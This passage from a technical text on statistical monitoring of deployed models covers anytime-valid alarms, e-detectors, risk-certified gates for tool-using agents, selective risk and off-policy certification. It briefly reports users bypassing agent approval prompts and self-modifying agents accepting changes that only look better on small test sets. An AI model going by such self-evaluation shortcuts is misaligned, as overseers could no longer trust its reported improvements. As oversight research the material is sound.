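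Past labels can make such an assumption plausible, but they can't confirm that it will hold tomorrow. It would have failed on the day of the faulty update, when the error rate jumped by 16 points at once. An operator who knows that the model or the refund policy has changed should therefore stop using the old window and start a new one at the change.

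## Raising an alarm when risk has risen

Many harmful changes happen without warning, and an alarm test has to detect them from the labels alone. Much of this work starts from the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which compares a model's risk since deployment with its risk before deployment.

### The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas

The operator chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest rise in risk that needs no intervention, and splits the error level $\delta$ into two parts, $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$, usually equal. The test has three steps:

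1. Before deployment, reviewers label a sample of fixed size. From it the operator computes an ordinary upper bound $U_0$ on the model's original risk $R_0$, which is wrong with probability at most $\delta_0$.
2. After deployment, the operator updates an anytime-valid lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk $\bar R_t$ with each new label or batch of labels. The probability that this bound is ever wrong is at most $\delta_1$.
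3. The operator raises an alarm as soon as $L_t>U_0+\varepsilon$.

The test's hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds $R_0+\varepsilon$. If this is true and both bounds are correct, then at every look

$$L_t\ \le\ \bar R_t\ \le\ R_0+\varepsilon\ \le\ U_0+\varepsilon ,$$

so there is no alarm. A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds fails, and the probability of that is at most $\delta_0+\delta_1=\delta$. The bound $U_0$ doesn't have to be anytime-valid, because the operator computes it only once. The losses may drift in any way after deployment, as long as they are independent and the operator uses a bound that allows for drift, such as the empirical-Bernstein mixture.

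The operator tests for a relative increase by comparing $L_t$ with $(1+\varepsilon)U_0$. If there is a fixed limit $\tau$, step 1 is unnecessary and the lower bound can use all of $\delta$. Zhang and colleagues keep this alarm rule but add predicted labels to narrow the bounds.

Suppose the shop tested its model on 1,000 past requests before launch and found 40 errors. With $\delta_0=2.5\%$, the exact upper bound on the original risk is 5.4%. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm needs a lower bound above 10.4%. If the original risk was 4%, the shop meant to tolerate a risk of at most 9%, but a lasting rise to 10% would probably never set off the alarm. A larger sample before launch would bring the alarm threshold closer to 9%.

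### What their experiments found

The main simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas uses two overlapping classes of points and the best possible classifier for data that is 25% class 1. This classifier gets 33% of class 1 wrong but only 6% of class 0, so its error rate rises with the share of class 1, from 12.7% at the original mix to 30% when class 1 makes up 90% of the data. If the tolerated increase in error is 5 percentage points, a shift becomes harmful once class 1 exceeds about 44% of the data.

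They computed $U_0$ from 1,000 labelled points, which placed it about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate. They then tried 20 mixes, with class 1 making up between 10% and 90% of the data, and ran 250 trials for each mix, drawing up to 2,000 labelled points in batches of 50. Stronger shifts took fewer labels to detect. Bounds that adapt to the variance detected harmful shifts more often than Hoeffding's, and the betting bound did best.

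The experiment with handwritten digits described earlier also included five separately trained networks, each tested on 25 random orderings of the data. Moving the digit within the frame was harmful for all five.

Another experiment used a photo classifier that gives a set of candidate answers, tuned so that the set misses the right answer at most 10% of the time. The loss is 1 if the set misses. Of the three strengths of fog added to the photos, only the thickest consistently raised the miss rate by more than the tolerated 5 points. Retuning the sets to miss at most 5% made them larger, so fog raised the miss rate less. Monitoring this loss therefore can't show whether the sets have become too large to be useful.

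In most of these experiments, the shift was present from the first deployed output, which suits a test of the running risk. Deployed systems more often work well for months before something changes.

### How an average since deployment hides a change

Suppose a system has produced $n$ outputs at risk $r_0$ when its risk jumps to $r_1$. The running risk reaches the limit $\tau$ only after another

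$$n\,\frac{\tau-r_0}{r_1-\tau}$$

outputs. After 9,000 outputs at a risk of 5%, a jump to 20% takes 4,500 more outputs to lift the average to 10%, even if the operator knows the risk exactly. In that time the system produces about 900 bad outputs, instead of the 225 it would have produced at the old rate.

In practice the operator has to estimate the risk, which takes even longer. With the simple empirical-Bernstein formula given earlier, the lower end of the 95% interval rises above 10% about 6,300 outputs after the jump if reviewers label every output. If they label one in twenty, as at the shop, it takes about 19,000 outputs.

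The delay in a monitor of the running risk is also proportional to how long the system has worked well. After 90,000 good outputs, the average would take 45,000 more outputs to reach the limit.

The same effect appears in a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas in which the share of class 1 rises from 25% to 85%, in steps of 10 percentage points after every 200 outputs. Their test consistently detects the harm. But based on the error rates above, the current risk exceeds the tolerated 17.7% after 400 outputs, while the running risk exceeds it only after about 950.

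The running risk is still the right measure if the operator cares about the total number of errors, for example because a contract allows a fixed error rate over the whole term.

### Testing the risk at each moment

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans and colleagues test the stricter hypothesis that the risk, given everything seen so far, is at or below $\tau$ at every moment. They use the earlier one-sided bet against a fixed limit, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, even if the losses depend on each other.

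Detection can still be slow under the stricter hypothesis, because the bettor's wealth can shrink a lot while the system is working well. Suppose the limit is 10% and the bettor always bets on a risk of 20%. Each failure doubles the wealth, and each success multiplies it by 8/9. The shop's reviewers label 450 of the first 9,000 outputs, and at a true risk of 5% these labels shrink the wealth to about $10^{-15}$. After the risk jumps to 20%, the wealth grows by about 4.4% per label. The bettor needs 783 labels to get back to 1 and another 67 to reach 20. Collecting these 850 labels takes 17,000 outputs, almost as many as the running risk needed.

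Timans and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this delay. With a constant small stake $\lambda$, $n$ labelled outputs without a failure before the change, and a risk of $\tau+\mu$ afterwards, the average delay is about

$$\frac{n\tau}{\mu}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda\mu}.$$

The term $n\tau/\mu$ is exactly how long the running risk would take to reach the limit after the same spotless record.

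In their experiments they therefore use an adaptive stake,

$$\lambda_t=\max\left\{0,\ \min\left\{\frac{\hat\mu_{t-1}-\tau}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}+(\hat\mu_{t-1}-\tau)^2},\ \frac{1}{2\tau}\right\}\right\},$$

where $\hat\mu_{t-1}$ and $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ are the mean and variance of the earlier losses. The bettor stakes nothing while the observed mean is at or below the limit, which protects the wealth. But if that mean covers the whole history, it takes the same 4,500 outputs to pass 10%, and the bettor doesn't start betting before then. Timans and colleagues let the operator use only the most recent labels instead, and warn that a short window can raise the chance of false alarms.

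If the operator uses the window only to set the stakes, the guarantee still holds, because the bettor may choose each stake in any way from past labels. If the operator also drops old rounds from the wealth, each window becomes a new game, and $\delta$ no longer bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

They tested the method with a limit of 10% and an error level of 10%, repeating each experiment 50 times:

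- An image classifier had to flag photos of house numbers mixed in with the objects it knew. The share of house numbers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps, over 1,500 steps. The bettor looked back 50 steps.
- A classifier of land use in satellite images, trained on 11 years of data, had to handle the next five years. Its loss was 1 when its set of candidate answers missed the right one. The stream ran for 2,000 steps, about 365 for each year, and the bettor looked back one year.
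- A model trained on a healthy ship's turbine had to predict the turbine's condition as it wore out, over about 12,000 recordings.

In all three, the adaptive bet had the shortest delays of the methods that guarantee a bound on false alarms. An alarm based on the raw running average reacted faster but raised too many false alarms. That comparison is weak evidence about the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which uses a lower confidence bound instead of the raw average.

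### Starting a new bet with every label

A bettor who started just after the change would have no losses to make up. Nobody knows when the change will come, so the operator can start a new test at every label and raise an alarm as soon as any test rejects. Podkopaev and Ramdas point to this construction, which Gary Lorden analyzed in 1971. Its guarantee is weaker than a single test's, because with endless new tests, each with a small chance of a false rejection, a false alarm may eventually become certain. The operator can still control the *average run length*, which is the average time to a false alarm when there is no harmful change. If each test has error level $\delta$, the average run length is at least $1/\delta$ labels.

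Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalize this idea. An *e-detector* is a running measure of evidence $M_t$ that starts at 0 and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_T]\le\mathbb{E}[T]$$

for every stopping time $T$ as long as no harmful change has occurred. An e-process, by contrast, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. Write $L_t=1+\lambda_t(\ell_t-\tau)$ for the betting factor of label $t$. Two simple e-detectors are

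$$M_t^{\text{SR}}=L_t\,(M_{t-1}^{\text{SR}}+1),\qquad M_t^{\text{CU}}=L_t\,\max(M_{t-1}^{\text{CU}},\,1).$$

SR stands for Shiryaev–Roberts and CU for CUSUM ("cumulative sum"). Both are older methods for industrial quality control and similar tasks. Here the betting factor replaces their likelihood ratio.

In the Shiryaev–Roberts version, the bettor adds one unit of money before each label and bets everything, so after $t$ labels the bettor has paid in $t$ units. If the risk has stayed within the limit, each bet is fair or unfavorable, so the bettor holds, on average, no more than the amount paid in. This is also true at a stopping time, which gives the inequality above. If the operator raises an alarm once $M_t\ge b$, the average number of labels before a false alarm is at least the average of $M$ at the alarm, which is at least $b$.

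CUSUM uses only the most successful of these games. Whenever the wealth falls below 1, the bettor starts a new game with wealth 1, so losses from a long good period do not have to be won back. When the tests in Lorden's construction are bets, the construction is this rule with the threshold $1/\delta$.

CUSUM's value never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts value, so with the same threshold it never raises an alarm earlier. An operator who knows the exact distribution of the data before the change can compensate by lowering CUSUM's threshold. Nobody knows that distribution for a drifting system, and Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts.

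At the shop, 50 labels a day make 18,250 a year. Suppose the operator sets $b$ to that number and uses the bet on a 20% risk. While the true risk is 5%, the Shiryaev–Roberts value averages about 17, far below the threshold. If the risk then jumps to 20%, CUSUM needs about

$$\frac{\log b}{\mathrm{kl}(0.20,\,0.10)}=\frac{9.81}{0.0444}\approx 221$$

labels to go from 1 to $b$. This takes four to five days, apart from the two-day label delay, and it takes no longer after a year of good work than after a week.

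Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that, for large $b$, any detector with an average run length of at least $b$ has a worst-case average delay of at least about $\log b$ divided by the relative entropy. They also construct a detector that attains this bound. Their result assumes independent losses with one distribution before the change and another after it. Cao studies how the delay depends on the label budget.

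The calculation also assumes that the bettor guessed the new risk correctly. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an operator can split the money among bets on different risks. With ten equal shares, the well-tuned bet has to grow ten times as much, which takes about 52 more labels here.

Shin and colleagues applied such a mixture to eight seasons of scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, to detect when the team improved. They assumed only that no game was decided by more than 80 points, and set the threshold to 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) also uses restarts, monitoring deployed loan-risk models with one betting factor per month.

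### Comparing recent labels with earlier ones

An e-detector needs a limit. An operator without one can still test whether the risk has changed since deployment by comparing the system's recent record with its earlier one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) turns any confidence sequence into such a test.

The simplest way is to raise an alarm when the current interval no longer overlaps with some earlier one. If the risk is constant, all the intervals contain it with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. But the current interval still uses all the old data, so the delay in detecting a change grows roughly with the square root of the time before it.

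Shekhar and Ramdas therefore build a second, *backward* confidence sequence at each look, which reads the labels from newest to oldest. It gives an interval for each possible length of the recent period, based only on the labels from that period. The operator raises an alarm when one of these intervals doesn't overlap with an interval of the ordinary forward sequence. To detect only increases in risk, the operator uses upper bounds for the forward sequence and lower bounds for the backward one, and raises an alarm when a lower bound exceeds an upper bound.

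The chance of a false alarm by label $t$ is at most $(t+1)\alpha$, because the forward sequence has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever failing and each of the $t$ backward sequences adds at most another $\alpha$. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the average run length is at least $1/(2\alpha)-3/2$. If the forward sequence hasn't failed before the change, the average delay is at most $3/(1-\alpha)$ times the number of new labels needed for the combined width of the old and new intervals to fall below the change in risk. This bound does not grow with the time before the change, but the system needs a long enough early record to measure its original risk, and the method cannot detect a model that was already bad on its first day if its risk has not changed since.

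In one simulation, the mean of normally distributed data with standard deviation 1 rises from 0 to 0.4 after 800 observations. In the run shown, the detector found the change at observation 1,264. Another simulation used a classifier whose risk rose by about 0.16. In both simulations, doubling the size of the change cut the average detection delay to about a quarter.

The method takes more computing than an e-detector, which only updates one number per label. An operator with a fixed limit can drop the forward sequence and raise an alarm when any backward lower bound exceeds $\tau$, but an e-detector is simpler for that purpose.

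### What the guarantees mean over a year

A 5% bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm holds however long monitoring continues. An average run length of one year, meaning that the first false alarm takes a year on average, is a much weaker guarantee. If false alarms come at a constant rate of one a year, there is a 63% chance of at least one in the first year.

A long average run length also doesn't rule out frequent early false alarms. A rule that raises one on the first day with probability 90%, and otherwise only after ten years, still has an average run length of about one year. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors can't behave this way. With threshold $b$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ labels is at most $t/b$. For the shop's threshold of 18,250, this bound is 1.9% for the first week and 8.2% for the first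 30 days. It reaches 100% for the full year, so it gives no guarantee over that period.

By the same inequality, if the shop multiplies its threshold by 20, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 5%. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold, this adds only 67 labels to it, or a little over a day of reviewing.

The operator can keep restarting the bet and still bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm by starting each new bet with a smaller amount, so that the amounts add up to at most 1. Shin and colleagues note that the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table compares the options when the risk jumps from 5% to 20% after one year and the limit is 10%. All the rules use the bet on a 20% risk. In the second row, the bet that starts at label $j$ gets the amount $1/(j(j+1))$.

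| Rule | Threshold | False alarm within 1 year | Within 10 years | Labels to detect the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet since launch | 20 | at most 5% | at most 5% | 31,800 |
| Restarts with shrinking amounts | 20 | at most 5% | at most 5% | 509 |
| Restarts, run length of 20 years | 365,000 | at most 5% | at most 50% | 288 |
| Restarts, run length of 1 year | 18,250 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 221 |

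These numbers are based on the wealth's average growth and don't account for random variation or overshoot. An adaptive bet would do much better than the constant one in the first row. The percentages are worst cases for a risk that stays exactly at the limit, and false alarms are much rarer if the system's risk is 5%.

For most deployed systems, the rule with a run length of 20 years seems the best choice. It detects the jump after about six days of reviewing, versus ten for the rule that bounds false alarms forever, and few models stay in service long enough for the difference in guarantees to matter. Ramdas also shows that the operator doesn't need to fix the service life in advance. If the shop retires the model at an unplanned time, the chance of a false alarm before then is at most the expected number of labels up to that time, divided by $b$.

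The threshold sets the run length in labels rather than days, and Ramdas proves that this is valid even if the operator uses past data to decide when to collect them. If the shop cuts its reviewing to 10 labels a day, the same threshold gives a run length of 100 years instead of 20, but detecting the jump takes 29 days instead of six.

The choice matters more for a company with many models. If 100 models each have an average run length of one year, the company could get a false alarm every three or four days. If each has an average run length of 20 years, at most five models are expected to raise a false alarm in the first year.

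## Letting the system act only while its risk is certified

A gate lets the system act only while the upper bound $U_t$ is at or below the limit $\tau$, so the chance that the system ever acts while its risk is above $\tau$ is at most $\delta$.

The proof takes two lines. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound is correct at every look. Whenever the system acts, we then have

$$R_t\ \le\ U_t\ \le\ \tau ,$$

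where the certificate gives the left inequality and the gate's rule gives the right one. Here $R_t$ is whichever risk the bound covers, such as the risk of a recent window. The proof doesn't mention the fallback or the repair, so the operator may choose both freely without weakening the guarantee.

The fallback must not cut off the supply of labels. If the model produces nothing while the gate is shut, no new evidence arrives and the gate can't reopen. The operator can avoid this by running the model in *shadow mode*. The model still makes a decision on every request and reviewers still check a sample, but staff decide what the customer receives.

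### What the gate costs

Even a system that is safe enough to act has to wait for labels first. If the shop's model has a true risk of 6%, the general rule means waiting about six days. During that time, 6,000 requests go to the fallback, although the model would have handled them within the limit.

A loose bound can prevent a system from being certified to act even when the sample is large. *CASEL* (2026) describes a method for deciding which actions a tool-using agent may carry out unchecked. The method calibrates its decision rule on 40,000 cases, each a random step from a different agent run. At a risk limit of 1.5%, it certifies the agent's unrestricted policy, whose true risk among executed actions is 0.48%. At 1.4% it has to restrict the agent, and at lower limits it certifies nothing, because its Hoeffding bound adds about one percentage point to the estimated risk. By the general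 rule, about 1,800 labelled actions would be enough to certify a risk of 0.48% against a limit of 1%, at an error level of 5%. Choosing among several decision rules on the same data would raise this number somewhat.

Shutting the gate is also only as safe as the fallback that handles the cases instead. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on agents in companies, points out that the share of deferred cases can't show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it doesn't include what happens to those cases. If the shop's overworked staff get 12% of refunds wrong and the model gets 6% wrong, shutting the gate doubles the number of errors. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, recommends regular drills in which the operator withdraws the agent and measures whether staff can take over in time. Staff lose this skill while the agent works well, and the loss doesn't show up in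 any of the agent's own metrics.

People may also bypass a gate that interrupts them too often. According to the published roadmap of the agent platform OpenClaw, cited in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), users who get approval prompts faster than they can read them switch to unattended mode and stop reading prompts altogether.

Some of the drawbacks of requiring a certificate come from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of harm. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies for industrial processes, allows three outcomes instead of two. It approves a policy if the upper bound on its risk is within the limit, rejects it if the risk estimate is above the limit, and otherwise gives no verdict. The system stays off in the last two cases, but the operator knows whether to repair it or collect more evidence.

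### A controller with seven actions

Lamaakal and colleagues build their gate into a controller that also chooses the repair. The controller compares recent data with a reference sample from the start of deployment. It tracks changes in the model's internal representation of the inputs, in its confidence and in its calibration. From these signals it computes a belief over four possibilities:

- no drift
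- covariate drift, in which the inputs change but the right answers to them don't
- concept drift, in which the right answers change
- subgroup drift, which affects only part of the inputs.

If $z_t$ stands for the current signals and $T_{d'd}$ for the probability of moving from state $d'$ to state $d$, the belief in state $d$ is

$$b_t(d)\ \propto\ p(z_t\mid d)\sum_{d'}T_{d'd}\,b_{t-1}(d').$$

The sum carries the previous belief forward, and the factor $p(z_t\mid d)$ gives more weight to states under which the new signals are likely. Lamaakal and colleagues trained this part on 200 synthetic episodes per dataset, each with a known type of drift.

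They used the same kind of simulation to produce a table of expected gains. A gain of 1 means the action lowers the window risk by 10 percentage points within 150 outputs.

| Action | Cost | Gain, covariate drift | Gain, concept drift | Gain, subgroup drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalibrate | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Adapt the model to recent inputs | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
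| Request $k$ labels | $0.05k$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Abstain or hand over | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Roll back | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Retrain | 12 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

While the gate is open, the controller chooses among the first four actions. It averages each action's gains, weighted by the controller's belief, subtracts a multiple of the action's cost and takes the action with the highest result. When the gate shuts, the controller abstains at once and schedules a rollback. If it has already rolled back within the last 400 outputs, it schedules retraining instead, at most once every 800 outputs. The belief therefore influences only the choice among low-cost actions, while rollback and retraining, which have higher costs, follow a fixed order.

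The experiments used three streams of images and a risk limit of 20%. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue samples from several hospitals, DomainNet contains images of objects in styles such as sketches, paintings and photographs, and the third stream adds artificial drift to small photographs. A violation is an output at which the deployed system's risk exceeds the limit. Recovery time is the number of outputs from the start of drift until the risk is back within the limit.

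| Stream | Controller | Violations | Total cost | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | without certificate | 7 | 18.7 | 98 |
| Camelyon17 | with certificate | 0 | 24.6 | 62 |
| DomainNet | without certificate | 11 | 22.5 | 141 |
| DomainNet | with certificate | 1 | 29.8 | 88 |
| Synthetic | without certificate | 8 | 16.8 | 84 |
| Synthetic | with certificate | 0 | 21.2 | 58 |

On Camelyon17, a monitor that only raised alarms had 46 violations at a cost of 3.2, while constant adaptation had 3 at a cost of 58.0. Lamaakal and colleagues also varied the total label budget on this stream. With 1,000 labels, the controller had 2 violations and took 86 outputs to recover; with 2,000, it had 1 violation and took 72; and with 5,000, it had none and took 55. The cost rose only from 21.4 at the smallest budget to 26.8 at the largest.

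The certificate as specified can't have produced these results, because the gate would never open at the published audit sizes. The reported costs also suggest that the gate opened. Fallback costs 0.3 units per output, so a gate that stayed shut would cost 300 units per 1,000 outputs, but the reported cost for the whole stream is 24.6. The violation counts and recovery times also contradict each other. By the published definitions, a controller with no violations never exceeds the limit, so its recovery time should be 0, but it is reported as 62. The experiments make it plausible that some gate of this kind helps, but they are weak evidence for how much.

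### Risk among accepted cases

Shutting down the whole system is a blunt response if it fails only on some kinds of cases. A *selective* gate decides case by case, and the relevant measure is then *selective risk*, the mean loss among accepted cases:

$$R^{\text{sel}}=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the system acts on case $i$ and 0 if it abstains. The share of cases it accepts is its *coverage*.

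Selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can be much higher than the share of all requests that get a wrong answer. A model that answers a tenth of all requests and gets half of those wrong gives a wrong answer on 5% of requests, but its selective risk is 50%. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) tested an earlier anytime-valid method that bounds failures per request. In a simulation with a limit of 10%, the method held that rate to 4.2%, but 14.7% of the accepted answers were wrong.

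Abstaining can bring selective risk below the limit, but there is a minimum price. Suppose the risk over all cases is $\mu$, which is above $\tau$, and the system abstains on a share $a$ of them. The accepted cases may have a mean loss of at most $\tau$, and the others have a loss of at most 1, so $\mu\le(1-a)\tau+a$. Rearranging gives the bound in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*:

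$$a\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

After the shop's faulty update, the model's risk is 20% and the limit is 10%, so it has to abstain on at least 11% of requests. Abstaining on 11% is enough only if every withheld decision would have been wrong. More labels or a tighter bound can't lower this minimum.

Abstaining also leaves fewer useful labels. If the shop's model accepts 40% of requests, a day's 50 random labels include only about 20 accepted decisions. Collecting the 29 clean labels needed to certify a 10% limit then takes about 73 reviews. The operator can sample only accepted cases so that every label counts, but then gets no evidence on whether the model could safely accept more.

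The choice of bound matters here as well. Lamaakal and colleagues bound the selective risk by dividing an upper bound on accepted failures per output by a lower bound on coverage. Suppose 1,000 random labels include 400 accepted decisions, 20 of them wrong. With ordinary Hoeffding bounds for a single look, this method gives an upper bound of 17.6%. But the 400 labels are themselves a random sample of the accepted decisions, and an exact 95% bound from them is 7.2%. Coverage doesn't need to be estimated, since the system's log records which cases it accepted.

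### Choosing how much to accept

Khosravi and Huo use e-processes to set the acceptance threshold $q$. They consider an organization that runs its own language model and has an automatic verifier that marks each answer as pass or fail. The model answers every question five times, and the uncertainty score is the share of answers that disagree with the most common one. The system releases an answer if the score is at most $q$.

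There are 15 candidate thresholds, and each has its own bettor, who bets against the statement "answers with a score of at most $q$ fail at a rate of at least $\tau$". An answer that $q$ would accept changes the wealth to

$$E_t(q)=E_{t-1}(q)\,\big(1-\lambda_t(\ell_t-\tau)\big),$$

and all other answers leave it unchanged. This is the reversed bet that certifies safety, applied only to accepted cases. The system uses the highest threshold whose bettor has become rich enough, and abstains if there is none. In the published settings, $\delta$ is 10% and each threshold gets a fifteenth of it, so the wealth has to reach 150 instead of 10. By the general rule, this more than doubles the number of labels.

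The verifier also checks the answers that the system withholds, because a more permissive threshold would have released them. If it checked only released answers, the guarantee would still hold, but the threshold could never become more permissive. Checking withheld answers takes little effort when the check is automatic, but a lot when people do it. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) deals with feedback that is easier to collect but less informative, such as a user's thumbs up or down instead of the correct answer.

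Under drift, a certificate of this kind shows only that the failure rate was below the limit at some time, because the bettor tests whether the rate has been at or above the limit all along. In the main version of the method, certification is permanent and the gate can't shut again after a harmful change, so the guarantee assumes that a safe threshold stays safe. Another version discards all certificates at scheduled times, and each restart takes about 100 to 400 answers. The theorem also lets the failure rate among $N$ released answers exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

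Khosravi and Huo first tested the method on eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. They ran it ten times on each set at each of six limits, and none of the 480 runs had a violation. On a set of medical exam questions, the model failed 31.5% of the time. With a limit of 20%, the system released 39.4% of its answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. It withheld the other 61%, whereas any method would have had to withhold at least 14% to meet the limit. The difference is partly because the uncertainty score separates right from wrong answers imperfectly.

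The 480 runs are weaker evidence than they appear. Each run went through the same few hundred or few thousand questions 30 times in shuffled order, and violations were counted only after the system had released 500 answers. In 150 of the runs, the system released no answers.

They also tested five models that kept learning from their own verified answers, replaying the models' 10,300 answers in 20 shuffled runs per model. At the main limits, the system released more than half of the answers for every model, again without a violation. But on the mathematics questions, the running failure rate peaked at 57.7%, above the 40% limit. Khosravi and Huo don't count this as a violation because the theorem allows a margin. In the same experiment, a simple fixed threshold had a lower peak of 44.4% but had violations in 12 of 20 runs, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

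A stress test used 16 unfavorable arrangements of the questions, such as easy ones before hard ones. The method had no violations, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 cases.

An experiment with fewer checks is most like the shop's situation. The verifier checked a random share of 2,000 answers to mathematics questions, again with a limit of 40%.

| Share checked | Answers until first certificate | Checks until then | Answers released | Runs with a violation |
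|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 92.8% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 69 | 86.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 62 | 70.6% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 71 | 46.7% | 6 of 20 |

The first certificate takes about 70 checks in every row, so checking less often delays it but doesn't increase the number of labels needed. The rise in violations is less reassuring, although 20 runs are too few to measure it well.

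### Returning to service

After a rollback or retraining, the labels already collected describe a system that is no longer running. *A-CPES* also applies this to changes in an agent's memory or tools, and requires a new validation after each change.

Suppose the controller of Lamaakal and colleagues rolls the model back but keeps the old model's losses in the window. At the next output, the window has hardly changed, so the gate is still shut. The controller must wait 400 outputs before a second rollback, so unless it had retrained recently, it would move on to retraining before reviewers had labelled any output of the restored model.

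With a classifier, the operator can avoid the wait by rescoring stored inputs. The right answer to a stored input doesn't depend on the model, so the operator can run the restored model on inputs that reviewers have already labelled and compute its losses. The shop's 1,000 labelled requests could yield a new certificate within minutes, under three conditions:

- The labels must record the right decision. A note that the old model's letter to a customer was misleading doesn't show whether the new model's letter is better.
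- The stored inputs must resemble current traffic. Requests from before the January policy change don't.
- The new model must not have learned from them. Lamaakal and colleagues retrain on all available labels, which leaves none for this purpose, so an operator should set some aside at random.

If the shop keeps retraining and testing on the same requests, some version will eventually pass by luck, so each attempt needs its own share of $\delta$. *PACE* (2026) studies this problem for agents that modify themselves. When an agent kept every change that looked better on a small test set, 33% to 53% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. An anytime-valid test accepted none of the false improvements and found the single real one, at error levels from 1% to 10% and with 20 to 80 test items. Such a test only compares a version with its predecessor, so an improved version's risk may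 still be above the limit.

Human approvals during the fallback period can be misleading evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that ten approvals without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. And if the reviewer stopped the bad actions, a clean record reflects the reviewer's skill. The operator needs the failure rate without review, so the labels should cover every action the system proposed, including those the reviewer rejected.

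Rescoring fails when the system's actions change what happens next. Suppose the new model may ask a customer for a photo before deciding. The old records show what followed an immediate decision, but not what the photo would have revealed. Shadow mode doesn't help, because the customer never receives the request. The operator can collect new labels in a limited trial, for example on small refunds. If the old model sometimes asked for a photo, the operator can instead reweight its records.

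Let $h(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the old policy took action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(a\mid x)$ the probability that the new one would. Each record gets the *importance weight* $w=\pi(a\mid x)/h(a\mid x)$, and the weighted loss has the right mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_h[w\,\ell\mid x]=\sum_a h(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{h(a\mid x)}\,\ell(x,a)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\ell(x,a).$$

The right-hand side is the new policy's risk in situation $x$. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applies the betting method to such weighted data and gives intervals valid at any time and any sample size. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) also allows the old policy to change while it collects the data. The old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one takes. For a gate, it helps to bet on $w(1-\ell)$, which is never negative and has a mean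 of 1 minus the risk. A lower bound on this mean gives an upper bound on the risk, even if some weights are very large.

Suppose the old model asked for a photo in a random 10% of cases and the new one always does. Records with a photo get a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 0. Even if the new policy never fails, the plain weighted bet needs about 5,100 labels to certify a limit of 10%, because the number of photo cases in the sample varies by chance. With 1,000 labels, this alone moves the weighted average by about 9 percentage points. Since the weights are known to have a mean of 1, the operator can cancel this variation by adding a bet on $w-1$. Certification then takes 29 photo cases without a failure, or about 290 labels. If the old model never asked for a photo, its labels could not certify the new policy, however many there were.

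The weights multiply when a policy takes several actions in a row. If the old policy had an even chance of taking each of the new policy's actions, only one ten-step record in 1,024 would match the new policy throughout. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), which evaluates treatment policies from patient records, has to use special measures to keep the effective sample from becoming too small. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless recommends that policies pass this kind of evaluation before deployment, because a wide interval shows the operator that the records can't support a decision.

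Filling the gaps with a model's predictions removes that warning. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) tested estimates for policies that recommend items absent from the old data. Every unsafe policy passed when the estimate used only predicted outcomes, and almost half still passed when it also used importance weights.

An operator with several possible repairs can compare them on the same records. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) does this for six policies in a simulation with 5,000 observations, and drops the clearly inferior ones early. The best policy's risk may still exceed the limit, so it has to pass the gate too. All these methods need records of randomized decisions and their probabilities, which the operator has to start collecting before anything goes wrong.

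## Deciding when to ask for labels

The shop's reviewers check one request in twenty, whether or not anything seems wrong. This fixed rate delays alarms. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 20%, an alarm with a threshold of 18,250 needs about 221 labels. Collecting them takes about 4,420 requests at this rate, compared with 221 if every request were labeled. An operator can try to shorten the delay by requesting fewer labels while the system works well and more when trouble seems likely.

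### Requests driven by past labels

Banerjee and Veeravalli developed this idea in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012). Their rule, DE-CuSum, uses past observations to decide when to observe next, under a limit on the share of time spent observing before a change. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that it clearly outperforms skipping observations on a preset schedule. For a related rule and normally distributed data, halving the number of observations lengthened the detection delay by less than 10%.

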